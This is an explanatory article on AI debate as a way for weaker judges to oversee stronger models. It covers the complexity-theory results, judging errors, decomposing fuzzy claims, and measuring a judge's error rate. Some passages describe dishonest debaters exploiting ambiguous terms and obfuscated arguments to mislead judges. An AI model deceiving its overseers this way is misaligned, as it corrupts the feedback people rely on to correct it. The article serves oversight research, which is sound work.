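# How judging errors add up over long natural-language arguments

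## How a debate reduces a long argument to one judgement

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model that people already trust, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as a way to train AI systems. The winning debater gets the reward, so if lying is harder than exposing a lie, training should push both debaters towards honesty. Debate is one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when the people who judge them have limited skill and time.

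It is already common for people to be unable to keep up with reading new work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. People can hardly read the proof, which would fill about 60,000 pages according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). They can still know that it is correct because it is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that checking a proof is not enough to understand it, and that the 722 AI-written manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 compete for a fixed supply of human attention.

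Outside mathematics, there is usually no tool like Lean to check an argument. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 software engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named the capacity to review code as their biggest bottleneck. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. The problem is worse for contracts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a machine-drafted contract matters, but no one can afford to have lawyers read each draft in full to produce one training signal.

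### A debate, round by round

In a recursive debate, the debaters keep breaking a claim into smaller claims until what remains is small enough to judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to explain the rules they tried out on human debaters at OpenAI in 2019.

Suppose a debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are actually eight. It must support this with smaller claims, so it says there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. These add up to nine, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the parts is wrong too. The opponent disputes the first part. The debater then splits that claim into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The first of these is true, so the opponent disputes the second. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, the halving continues until a single number is left. Here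 the debater might end up claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge can settle the debate by dividing 9 by 3.

The same thing can happen in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. The opponent alleges that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function's steps, and the opponent objects to a single call to an outside library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge then looks up the version number, and nobody has to read the whole change.

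Written out in full, the argument would be a tree, with the main claim at the top and the steps that support each claim beneath it. The leaves are the steps that nobody breaks down further. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers behind the 2019 experiments, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has a tree in mind and the other travels down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent who wants to win can find nothing better to attack than a sound leaf, that is evidence for the whole tree. Steps that neither side disputes count as granted.

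If every claim rests on ten steps and the tree is three levels deep, it has 1,000 leaves. A debate follows only one path through the tree, so the debater states 30 steps, ten at each level, and the judge rules on one.

Barnes and colleagues adopted this structure after looser debates failed. When people argued in free text, the dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question or pretend not to understand it, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Under the recursive rules, each debater had 250 characters per round for a claim and its supporting steps, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

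### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that debate under optimal play can then decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes.

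The proof is short. Let H be the judge's algorithm and c the claim. Alone, the judge can decide only what H(c) decides. If a debater may add a supporting statement a₁, the claim succeeds when some a₁ makes H(c, a₁) come out true. Problems of that form make up the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Once an opponent may answer with b₁, the debater needs a statement that survives every answer:

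there is an a₁ such that, for every b₁, H(c, a₁, b₁) is true.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". A standard theorem of complexity theory is that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form with polynomially many exchanges, so perfect debaters who take turns will settle any such problem.

Counting primes shows how much less work the judge does than the debaters. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to test one by one. In a debate about how many of them are prime, the debaters halve the range 100 times, and the judge only has to do some additions and test whether one number is prime.

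A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), reduces the judge's work further. In its protocol, one debater writes down the value at every gate of a logical circuit, and the other names a gate where the value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments only as analogies, and they did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that, in principle, a debate could settle questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

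### A person in place of the algorithm

No one can write human judgement down as an algorithm, so the later theory models it as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step. An argument is then a set of instructions, possibly in plain language, that consults this oracle.

The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search the literature, drop any study with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and pool the results with a stated statistical model. Much of this is mechanical, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, and each such question goes to the oracle. The debaters predict how a human expert would answer these questions,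 and only those that reach the actual judge count towards the judging effort.

Treating the judge as a black box also explains why there are two debaters. Complexity theory has methods that let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) note that the main theorems behind these methods fail when the computation uses a black box. Having provers compete makes efficient checking possible again.

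Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct, so the judge cannot be wrong. Anyone applying the theory to real judges has to allow for error.

### A constructed example: coffee in exam weeks

The following argument that a university should subsidise coffee in exam weeks is a made-up example, and no one has run a debate on it. It reuses the caffeine question and adds the practical and evaluative steps needed for a decision.

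| Step under the main claim | Leaf | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A. Caffeine improves students' learning | A1. The trials that found a benefit have no clear methodological flaws | empirical |
| | A2. Those trials measured exam results, not just alertness | empirical |
| | A3. The benefit extends to students who already drink coffee every day | empirical |
| B. A subsidy would raise students' caffeine intake | B1. Students buy more coffee at half the price | empirical |
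| | B2. The extra coffee does not merely replace tea and energy drinks | empirical |
| | B3. The campus cafés can meet the extra demand | empirical |
| C. The benefit outweighs the lost sleep and the cost | C1. Slightly better exam results are worth two weeks of shorter nights | evaluative |
| | C2. The money would do less good if spent on longer library hours | evaluative |
| | C3. Spending common funds on coffee drinkers is fair to everyone else | evaluative |

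The aggregation rule, which determines a claim's answer from the answers to the steps below it, is "all must hold" at both levels. The tree has depth d = 2, since two splits separate the main claim from the leaves, and width q = 3, since each claim rests on three steps. In a full check, the judge would assess N = qᵈ = 9 steps. The per-step error rate, e, is how often the judge gives the wrong verdict on a single step.

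In a debate, the debater in favour of the subsidy might state A, B and C. The opponent disputes C, the debater supports it with C1, C2 and C3, and the opponent disputes C1. The judge then has to decide whether slightly better results are worth the shorter nights. If the judge decides they are not, the argument for the subsidy fails because it depends on C. Otherwise the debater in favour wins, even though the judge has not looked at any trials.

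### What the theorem presumes

Put the coffee tree next to the prime numbers and it becomes clear how much the 2018 result takes for granted.

Every step must have a definite answer. The question of whether a number is prime has one, but C1 is what this field calls a fuzzy claim, one that competent judges have no clear, agreed criteria for deciding. Some researchers leave such claims out. Buhl and colleagues, for example, restrict their safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use) to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and exclude anything that depends on value judgements.

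The answers to the steps must also determine the answer to the claim above. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define a split as acceptable only if the rule returns the correct answer to the claim when given correct answers to the steps. Addition guarantees this for primes. In the coffee tree, A fails the test. Its three leaves concern the trials that found a benefit and omit those that found none, so the leaves could all be true even if caffeine did nothing for learning. An opponent who could dispute only leaves would then have nothing to attack. The rules that Barnes and colleagues used allow an objection to the structure of an argument, but the judge must then decide whether the split is fair, which is harder than judging most of the leaves.

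Then the judge has to be right about every leaf the debate might reach, so e must be zero. Irving and colleagues doubt that people meet this standard unaided. They cite belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and suggest remedies such as majority votes and training for judges. Buhl and colleagues ask only that human input reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions judges actually face.

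Last, the debaters must be able to find any flaw in the argument. The proof guarantees this by giving them unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed step can take far more computation than producing the steps. An argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate is called an obfuscated argument, and the original protocol has no defence against it.

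### Three different failures

When a debate about the coffee subsidy goes wrong, it matters a good deal which part of it failed.

Suppose the trials measured only alertness, so that A2 is false. The opponent goes straight to A2 and explains the problem, but the judge accepts the step anyway, having always worked better after an espresso. e measures this kind of mistake by the judge. A more careful judge, or several of them, might have avoided it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on debate research at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes random errors of this kind, which more sampling can average out, from systematic errors, which persist however many samples are taken.

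Suppose the opponent overlooks A2 and disputes A1 instead. The judge correctly rules that the trials were well run, and the case for the subsidy wins even though A2 is false. The opponent made the mistake, so a better judge would not prevent it. A review of the judge's rulings would not reveal it either, because the judge never ruled on A2.

Zhang and colleagues separate these two in a related setting, where a person questions a single AI system. They use one probability for the system adequately answering a legitimate question and another for the person carrying out the check correctly. Their model cannot represent a third kind of problem, because it allows only statements that are definitely true or false.

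That third kind is real uncertainty about the answer. In B2, for example, nobody knows before the university has tried a subsidy whether the extra coffee would replace energy drinks, and a well-informed judge might put the chance that it would not at 60%. Under the rules, the judge must still answer yes or no. Either verdict may turn out wrong, and that would not show that the judge had reasoned badly or that a debater had missed something. A trial run in one exam season would reduce this uncertainty, which a better judge could not do.

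Real uncertainty is easy to mistake for judging error, and the formal model can represent both in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their 2023 protocols to an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. An oracle that says yes to B2 six times in ten could represent judges who are careless about a settled question, or careful judges who disagree because the evidence is mixed.

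## Breaking a fuzzy claim into steps a judge can decide

A debate about prime numbers works because everyone agrees on how to halve a range and how to test whether a number is prime. But people usually need help with questions like whether a policy is wise or a body of research is sound, and it isn't obvious that such claims can be broken into steps at all.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from a November 2024 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Experts reliably agree on the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, because the criteria for success are clear. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to judge. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus even though hardly anyone could define what makes it one. Bowkis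 and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that light was supposed to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the goal has been met. People arguing about whether the coffee subsidy is fair may not agree on what "fair" means. They do agree on what it means for marks to rise, but it is hard to check whether the subsidy raised them, because marks can rise for many other reasons.

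### Four tests for a decomposition

The formal definition that Li and colleagues give of a decomposition is stricter than it looks. The oracle that stands in for the judge receives nothing but the text of a question, so the same words must get the same answer wherever they occur, and the rest of the argument can't affect that answer. Before the debate starts, both sides also accept an aggregation rule M. Write L(x) for the correct answer to a claim x, and z₁, …, z_q for the answers to its steps y₁, …, y_q. Then the definition requires that

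M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every step i.

At a leaf, L is simply the judge's reply to a single question.

Anyone designing a decomposition can turn this into four tests:

- Meaning: each step means the same wherever it appears.
- Context: the answer to a step does not depend on other steps that the judge cannot see.
- Sufficiency: the steps together settle the claim above them.
- Decidability: the judge can decide each leaf.

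A machine-checked proof, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, passes all of these tests. In Lean, every symbol refers to one definition, so its meaning can't change halfway through. Each step comes with a list of the assumptions it may use, and a small program called the kernel checks the step mechanically, using nothing else. The rules of logic guarantee that the steps together prove the theorem, so a proof of ten million steps is as trustworthy as a proof of ten. People still have to judge whether the formal statement at the top matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that only requires reading a few definitions, however long the proof is.

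### Vague terms

The sorites paradox shows how a series of acceptable steps can lead to a false conclusion. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The same trick can be used on leaf C1 of the coffee argument, that slightly better exam results are worth two weeks of shorter nights. Better results are certainly worth losing zero minutes of sleep a night. If they are worth losing m minutes, they are worth losing m + 1, since nobody would notice the extra minute. After 480 such steps, they are worth losing all eight hours. An honest opponent has to dispute one particular step, but no step looks worse than its neighbours, and the judge will probably accept whichever one the opponent picks.

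Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in such arguments. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. If he is right, exactly one of the 480 steps is false and the judge is mistaken to accept it, but no debater could find out which step it is.

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) considers the many acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. Each puts the boundary at a different minute. The claim that every step holds is false under all of them, although no single step is. An opponent looking for a definitely false leaf will therefore not find one, even though the argument fails.

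Other philosophers allow degrees of truth. If "worth it" declines evenly from fully true at 0 minutes to fully false at 480, each one-minute step is true to degree 1 − 1/480, or about 0.998. A judge who must answer yes or no rounds each step up to yes, and after 480 steps has accepted a claim that is completely false.

A designer can avoid settling this dispute by replacing the vague term "shorter nights" with "30 minutes less sleep a night" before the debate begins. Whoever picks the number then does some of the judging.

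### Ambiguous terms

A vague term has no clear boundary, while an ambiguous term has several meanings that a dishonest debater can switch between. Barnes and colleagues constantly ran into this kind of switching in their physics debates. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

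If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and the character limit left the opponent little room to explain the switch. The judge could not rule against everyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

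Splitting an argument makes this worse. Barnes and colleagues point out that separating a small piece from its context is likely to introduce ambiguity. The words that would settle its meaning are often in the part the judge no longer sees.

### Evidence that counts only in combination

Suppose one leaf says that students who took caffeine gained three marks, and another says that students who took a placebo also gained three marks. A judge can't tell from either figure alone whether caffeine works, but the two together suggest that it doesn't. A judge who sees only the first leaf and has to decide whether it supports the claim that caffeine works will probably say yes. This is a failure of context, because the right answer depends on the other leaf.

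This case is easy to fix by putting both figures into one step. But each merger makes a leaf longer, and if enough pieces of evidence depend on each other, the judge ends up reading all of the evidence.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the evidence can be split into separate parts. Suppose people would accept a statistical modelling assumption if a majority of the correct published papers supported it. The judge can then assess each paper in its own step, without seeing the others, and a majority vote decides whether to accept the assumption. However, every paper counts equally, whether it reports a large trial or a small one, and even if several rely on the same data.

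Li and colleagues also require a split to be one that people can easily verify as valid. The rule may reject a correct split that is hard to verify, and a debater who proposes a rejected split loses immediately. This protects the judge from bad splits, but a debater whose only good argument has a complicated structure can't use that argument.

### Expertise that nobody can write down

Sometimes an expert knows that a claim is true, but there is no usable tree for it. Barnes and Christiano observed in *Debate update* (2020) that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer. They can far less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes the answer with 90% confidence and that a layperson can verify at every step. Experts think in concepts that make their reasoning short, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. The discussion below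 the post gives the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner, which a debater can report but cannot break into steps.

Writing the argument out in full doesn't always help. In two partly worked-out honest arguments about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect.

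Bowkis and colleagues expect that experts will still disagree about some steps of a hard research question. One of their examples is how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. They still think splitting is useful as long as each step is easier to judge correctly than the whole question. They call it an open question how often that is true in AI alignment research.

### Repairs for unclear claims

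Barnes and Christiano responded to these problems with changes to the rules, several of which they had developed with colleagues in 2019.

Under the revised debate rules, the judge no longer decides whether a claim is true, because some claims seem neither true nor false. "The King of France is bald" is one example, since France has no king. Instead, both debaters answer a question and the judge decides which answer is better. This suits fuzzy claims, because a judge who cannot say exactly how much sleep a better mark is worth may still see that one answer is more sensible than the other. The judge can still end up choosing a poor answer if both are poor.

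Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything said after that statement. In the iceberg debate, the opponent would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent can tell which half of the argument to attack. If they contradict each other or the original debater, the opponent shows the contradiction to the judge. Barnes and colleagues proved that, in theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

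Human debaters can't be copied partway through a debate, so in experiments with people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer instead, or the debaters could replay the debate from that point. Barnes and colleagues had doubts about the method for AI systems too. It rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same system. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own, and that training might therefore be unstable.

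Another repair deals with true statements that are misleading together. Every round includes an extra question: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better overall? An honest debater who accepts every step but rejects what the steps seem to imply can take the debate to that question. This directly checks whether the steps are enough to support the conclusion, but it works only if the judge can see the gap once a debater has pointed it out.

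Finally, Barnes and Christiano added a question-definer, who settles what the original question means. This person sees requests about the wording but not the debate, and knows about as much physics as the judge. This is a sensible way to stop arguments about definitions in a physics puzzle. With the coffee subsidy, however, whoever defined "fair" would decide much of the case.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

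*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by the research non-profit Ought (2020), describes an experiment that tried step-by-step judging on claims that are neither mathematical nor scientific. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations intended to undermine the argument.

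Each judge saw only part of the argument, and none saw the whole review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and under the "all must hold" rule, the argument passed only if every step did.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It compared three versions of the arguments: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the full tree with subclaims, which averaged 4.2 steps. People who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. Their median estimate of the probability that a claim was true was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 correctly.

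| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Full tree, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With the full tree, ten of the eleven claims that passed were true, but the procedure also rejected 14 true claims. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. It picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. When it instead took the median judgement on each step and required at least 75% confidence, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought concluded that the method could separate some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, and that the results did not show whether the full tree was any better than plain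 quotations.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and even when the claim was false, their average estimate was above 50% on most steps. Ought examined the mistakes made under one fixed setting, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

In eight of the nine, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement, so the subclaims were not sufficient to establish the claim. Ought had asked the judges almost exactly the question that Barnes and Christiano's repair relies on, and they still missed the gap. The setup did put the repair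 at a disadvantage, because the second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation states that something is absent.

Other mistakes came from missing context, which can lead even a judge who reasons well to the wrong answer. In one case, quotations that called a film's characters "kids" and "brats" supported the false claim that the film was about high-school activists. Details scattered through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. In Ought's description of the general pattern, the probability of a claim S is above 0.6 given only a quotation q, written P(S | q), but below 0.1 given the full text t as well, written P(S | q, t).

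Six of the rejected true claims had evidence too indirect for a small tree. One review described scene after scene of a decent woman suffering other people's rudeness. The paragraph was favourable to the film as a whole, although no single sentence was. Ought hoped larger trees would help with such cases, but they would also divide the paragraph further.

Ought lists other weaknesses in its experiment. Its staff wrote the claims, and whoever wrote a claim also wrote the argument for it. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they knew more than they should have.

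More recent tests of debate have mostly avoided fuzzy claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers only domains with verifiable answers, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists fuzzy tasks as future work. A small experiment on film reviews is therefore some of the most direct evidence on whether people can judge arguments about fuzzy claims one step at a time.

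### Whether reasons can be weighed one at a time

Leaves C1 to C3 are value judgements, and some philosophers would deny that anyone can assess them separately. Jonathan Dancy, who set out his view most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), is a holist about reasons. He holds that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. In one of his examples, my having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it, but it stops being a reason once I discover that you stole the book from the library.

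The coffee argument can change in the same way. Better exam results count in favour of the subsidy, but if the university grades on a curve and everyone's marks rise together, nobody's grade improves. A judge who rules on C1 without knowing how the university grades lacks a fact that may decide the question.

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that some things are "organic wholes", whose value is not the sum of the values of their parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does mere consciousness, but someone's conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. Moore believed that each part keeps its own value inside the whole. On his account, a judge could value every part correctly and still get the total wrong, which is a failure of sufficiency. If Dancy is right, the failure comes earlier, because the judge can't tell what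 a part contributes without seeing the rest.

W. D. Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that certain features of an act, such as keeping a promise, always count in its favour, even when something else outweighs them. If he is right, a judge can at least establish separately what counts for and against the subsidy. The judge would still have to compare the strengths of these considerations.

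Decision analysts check separability case by case, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa give conditions for it in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). To apply their approach to the coffee subsidy, we could offer the judge a choice between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings better marks and full nights of sleep, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only better marks and tails brings only full nights. Both give an even chance of each good. If the judge is indifferent between the tosses at every level of marks and sleep, the judge can score marks and sleep separately and add the scores. Otherwise the judge cares about the combination, and separate leaves will misrepresent the judge's values.

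Some decomposition may still be possible if holism is true. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can depend on context and still follow general principles, as long as the principles include the relevant conditions. A designer could then write "the university does not grade on a curve" into C1. Dancy doubts that anyone could list all of these conditions. A practical decision may not need a full list, but the list must include anything that would change the verdict, and the designer may not know what that is.

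### What a mistake about values is

The per-step error rate e depends on what counts as a wrong verdict. In the formal model, the judge's replies are correct by definition, so e is zero and the model provides no useful standard for identifying wrong verdicts.

If there are moral facts, the judge is mistaken whenever the verdict doesn't match them, as with an empirical claim, although nobody has an answer key. If no fact settles whether better marks are worth the lost sleep, people can still adopt a standard. They might count a verdict as mistaken if the judge would withdraw it after learning more and thinking longer. This resembles Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952), an imaginary person who is fully informed and impartial and whose reactions determine what is right. A university could estimate this kind of error by giving some of its judges more information and an extra day, then counting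 how many change their verdicts. Alternatively, it could use its own published priorities as the standard. A verdict would then be mistaken if it misapplied those priorities, and a judge could apply them correctly even if students think they are bad.

These standards can give different error rates for the same verdicts, so a figure for e means little without the standard used to measure it.

If a standard gives each question one answer, at least one of two contradictory verdicts on the same question must be wrong. Suppose a judge answers 100 value questions, each in two wordings that mean the same thing, and contradicts itself on 20 of them. Then at least 20 of its 200 verdicts are wrong, so e is at least 10%. It could be much higher, since the judge can also give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

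Judges will probably have trouble with questions on which they already hold views. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluation of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. A judge who dislikes subsidies may therefore reject C3 whatever the debaters say. The judge could still be right about fairness, but the debate would not have informed the verdict.

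### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent tasks. Barnes and Christiano think it plausible that for a substantial proportion of the knowledge in an AI model, there is an argument that may be very long but whose every step a person can understand. In other words, a huge imaginary organisation could work out the answer if each member spent a short time on one question and passed parts of it to others who worked in the same way.

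Dividing long thought among many people may be possible because a person who thinks about a problem for years also works on one small question at a time. If long thought consists of such small questions, dividing it changes only who does the work. Debate also requires less than the imaginary organisation, whose members would have to invent good decompositions themselves. In a debate, a good decomposition only has to exist and be one that a capable AI system can find.

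Answering small questions in isolation can even be an advantage. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* describes a method in which a language model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. Something irrelevant in the original question is then less likely to influence the model's answers without being mentioned, so its written reasoning reflects more faithfully how it reached its answer. A human judge who doesn't know which side a step helps might be less biased for the same reason, although Ought's film reviews show how much such a judge can miss.

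One argument against the hypothesis is that a person who thinks about a problem for years remembers earlier questions, forms new concepts and gets better at choosing the next question, while someone who sees one step for ten minutes does none of this. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and present debate as a way of checking the first kind. If an AI system recognises a good research proposal much as an experienced reviewer does, there may be no chain of steps to check.

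Another objection, from a commenter on their post, is that most heated disputes are between people with different worldviews, and a worldview is largely consistent with itself. Whenever an argument contradicts one of a person's beliefs, their other beliefs give them a reason to reject one of its steps. Two people with different worldviews will therefore not agree on which steps are valid, however small the steps are.

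The hypothesis is probably true of some fuzzy questions and false of others, so a designer has to test the particular argument.

### The coffee argument under the four tests

Some leaves of the coffee tree need little work. One is whether the trials measured exam results (A2). Everyone understands this question the same way, and a judge can answer it from the published papers. Other leaves fail at least one test, though a designer can often improve them by rewording. The numbers here, like the rest of the example, are made up.

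| Leaf | Problem | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The trials have no clear flaws | Meaning: judges draw the line at "clear" in different places | Each trial used random assignment and kept at least 90% of its students to the end |
| B2. The extra coffee does not merely replace other drinks | Decidability: nobody has the data | Students' total caffeine intake rose during a trial week at half price |
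| C1. Slightly better results are worth two weeks of shorter nights | Context: the answer depends on how large the benefit is, which belongs under A | A gain of two marks in 100 is worth 30 minutes less sleep a night for 14 nights, with no grading on a curve |
| C3. The spending is fair to everyone else | Decidability: the judges share no standard of fairness | The subsidy complies with the university's published rules on common funds |

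Claim A still fails on sufficiency. Adding a leaf about the trials that found no benefit would help, as would a rule that pools all the trials.

Claim C has a less visible problem in its aggregation rule. Under "all must hold", the claim fails if any one of its three leaves fails. If the subsidy would help hundreds of students a great deal and be very slightly unfair to the rest, most people would weigh the benefit against the unfairness. Under this rule, a failure of C3 alone is enough to reject the subsidy. A designer who wants the judge to weigh the considerations has to put them together in one leaf, and that leaf is not much easier to judge than whether the benefit outweighs the costs.

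With the new wording, a judge can decide C3 by reading the rules, and two judges will probably agree. But a student might object that the rules themselves favour coffee drinkers, and the tree no longer includes that question about fairness.

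## Measuring how often the judge gets a step wrong

Two judges who agree on the reworded C3 may both be wrong. To estimate the per-step error rate e, someone has to give the judge steps whose right answers are known and count its mistakes. For A2, a university could collect several hundred published caffeine trials, have two researchers work out what each one measured, and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs.

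### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A judge can accept a bad step or reject a good one. If the main claim is false, an honest opponent leads the judge to a bad step, and the judge upholds the claim only by accepting that step. If the main claim is true, a dishonest opponent has to attack a good step, and the judge rejects the claim if they reject that step.

Let a be the share of bad steps that the judge accepts, r the share of good steps that it rejects, and b the share of tested steps that are bad. The overall error rate is then

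e = b·a + (1 − b)·r.

So e depends on the test as well as on the judge. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI models on 1,860 steps from proofs of competition mathematics problems, and 42% of those steps were bad. GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of the bad steps and rejected 2% of the good ones, so its e was 37%. At those rates, its e would have been 2.6% if only 1% of the steps had been bad, and a judge that accepted every step would have had a lower e of 1%.

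Benchmarks usually combine accuracy on good items with accuracy on bad ones to avoid rewarding such judges. ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, uses the harmonic mean of the two (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. When Pandit and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same task, it recognised 98% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 1% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average is 49%, while the harmonic mean is 2.5%.

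### How many test judgements are needed

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes in n test judgements. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this happening is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

Since ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, taking logarithms gives e ≈ 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 faultless judgements in a row to show that e is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Twenty show only that e is below about 14%.

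The judge can make a few mistakes and still pass, but the test has to be longer.

| Mistakes seen | Judgements needed to show e is below 1% | Judgements needed to show e is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. To show that both a and r are below 1%, a tester needs at least 300 bad steps and 300 good ones. If 5% of the steps in ordinary arguments are bad, the tester has to label about 6,000 steps to find 300 bad ones. Inserting mistakes takes less work, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, warn that an inserted flaw may not resemble the errors models make.

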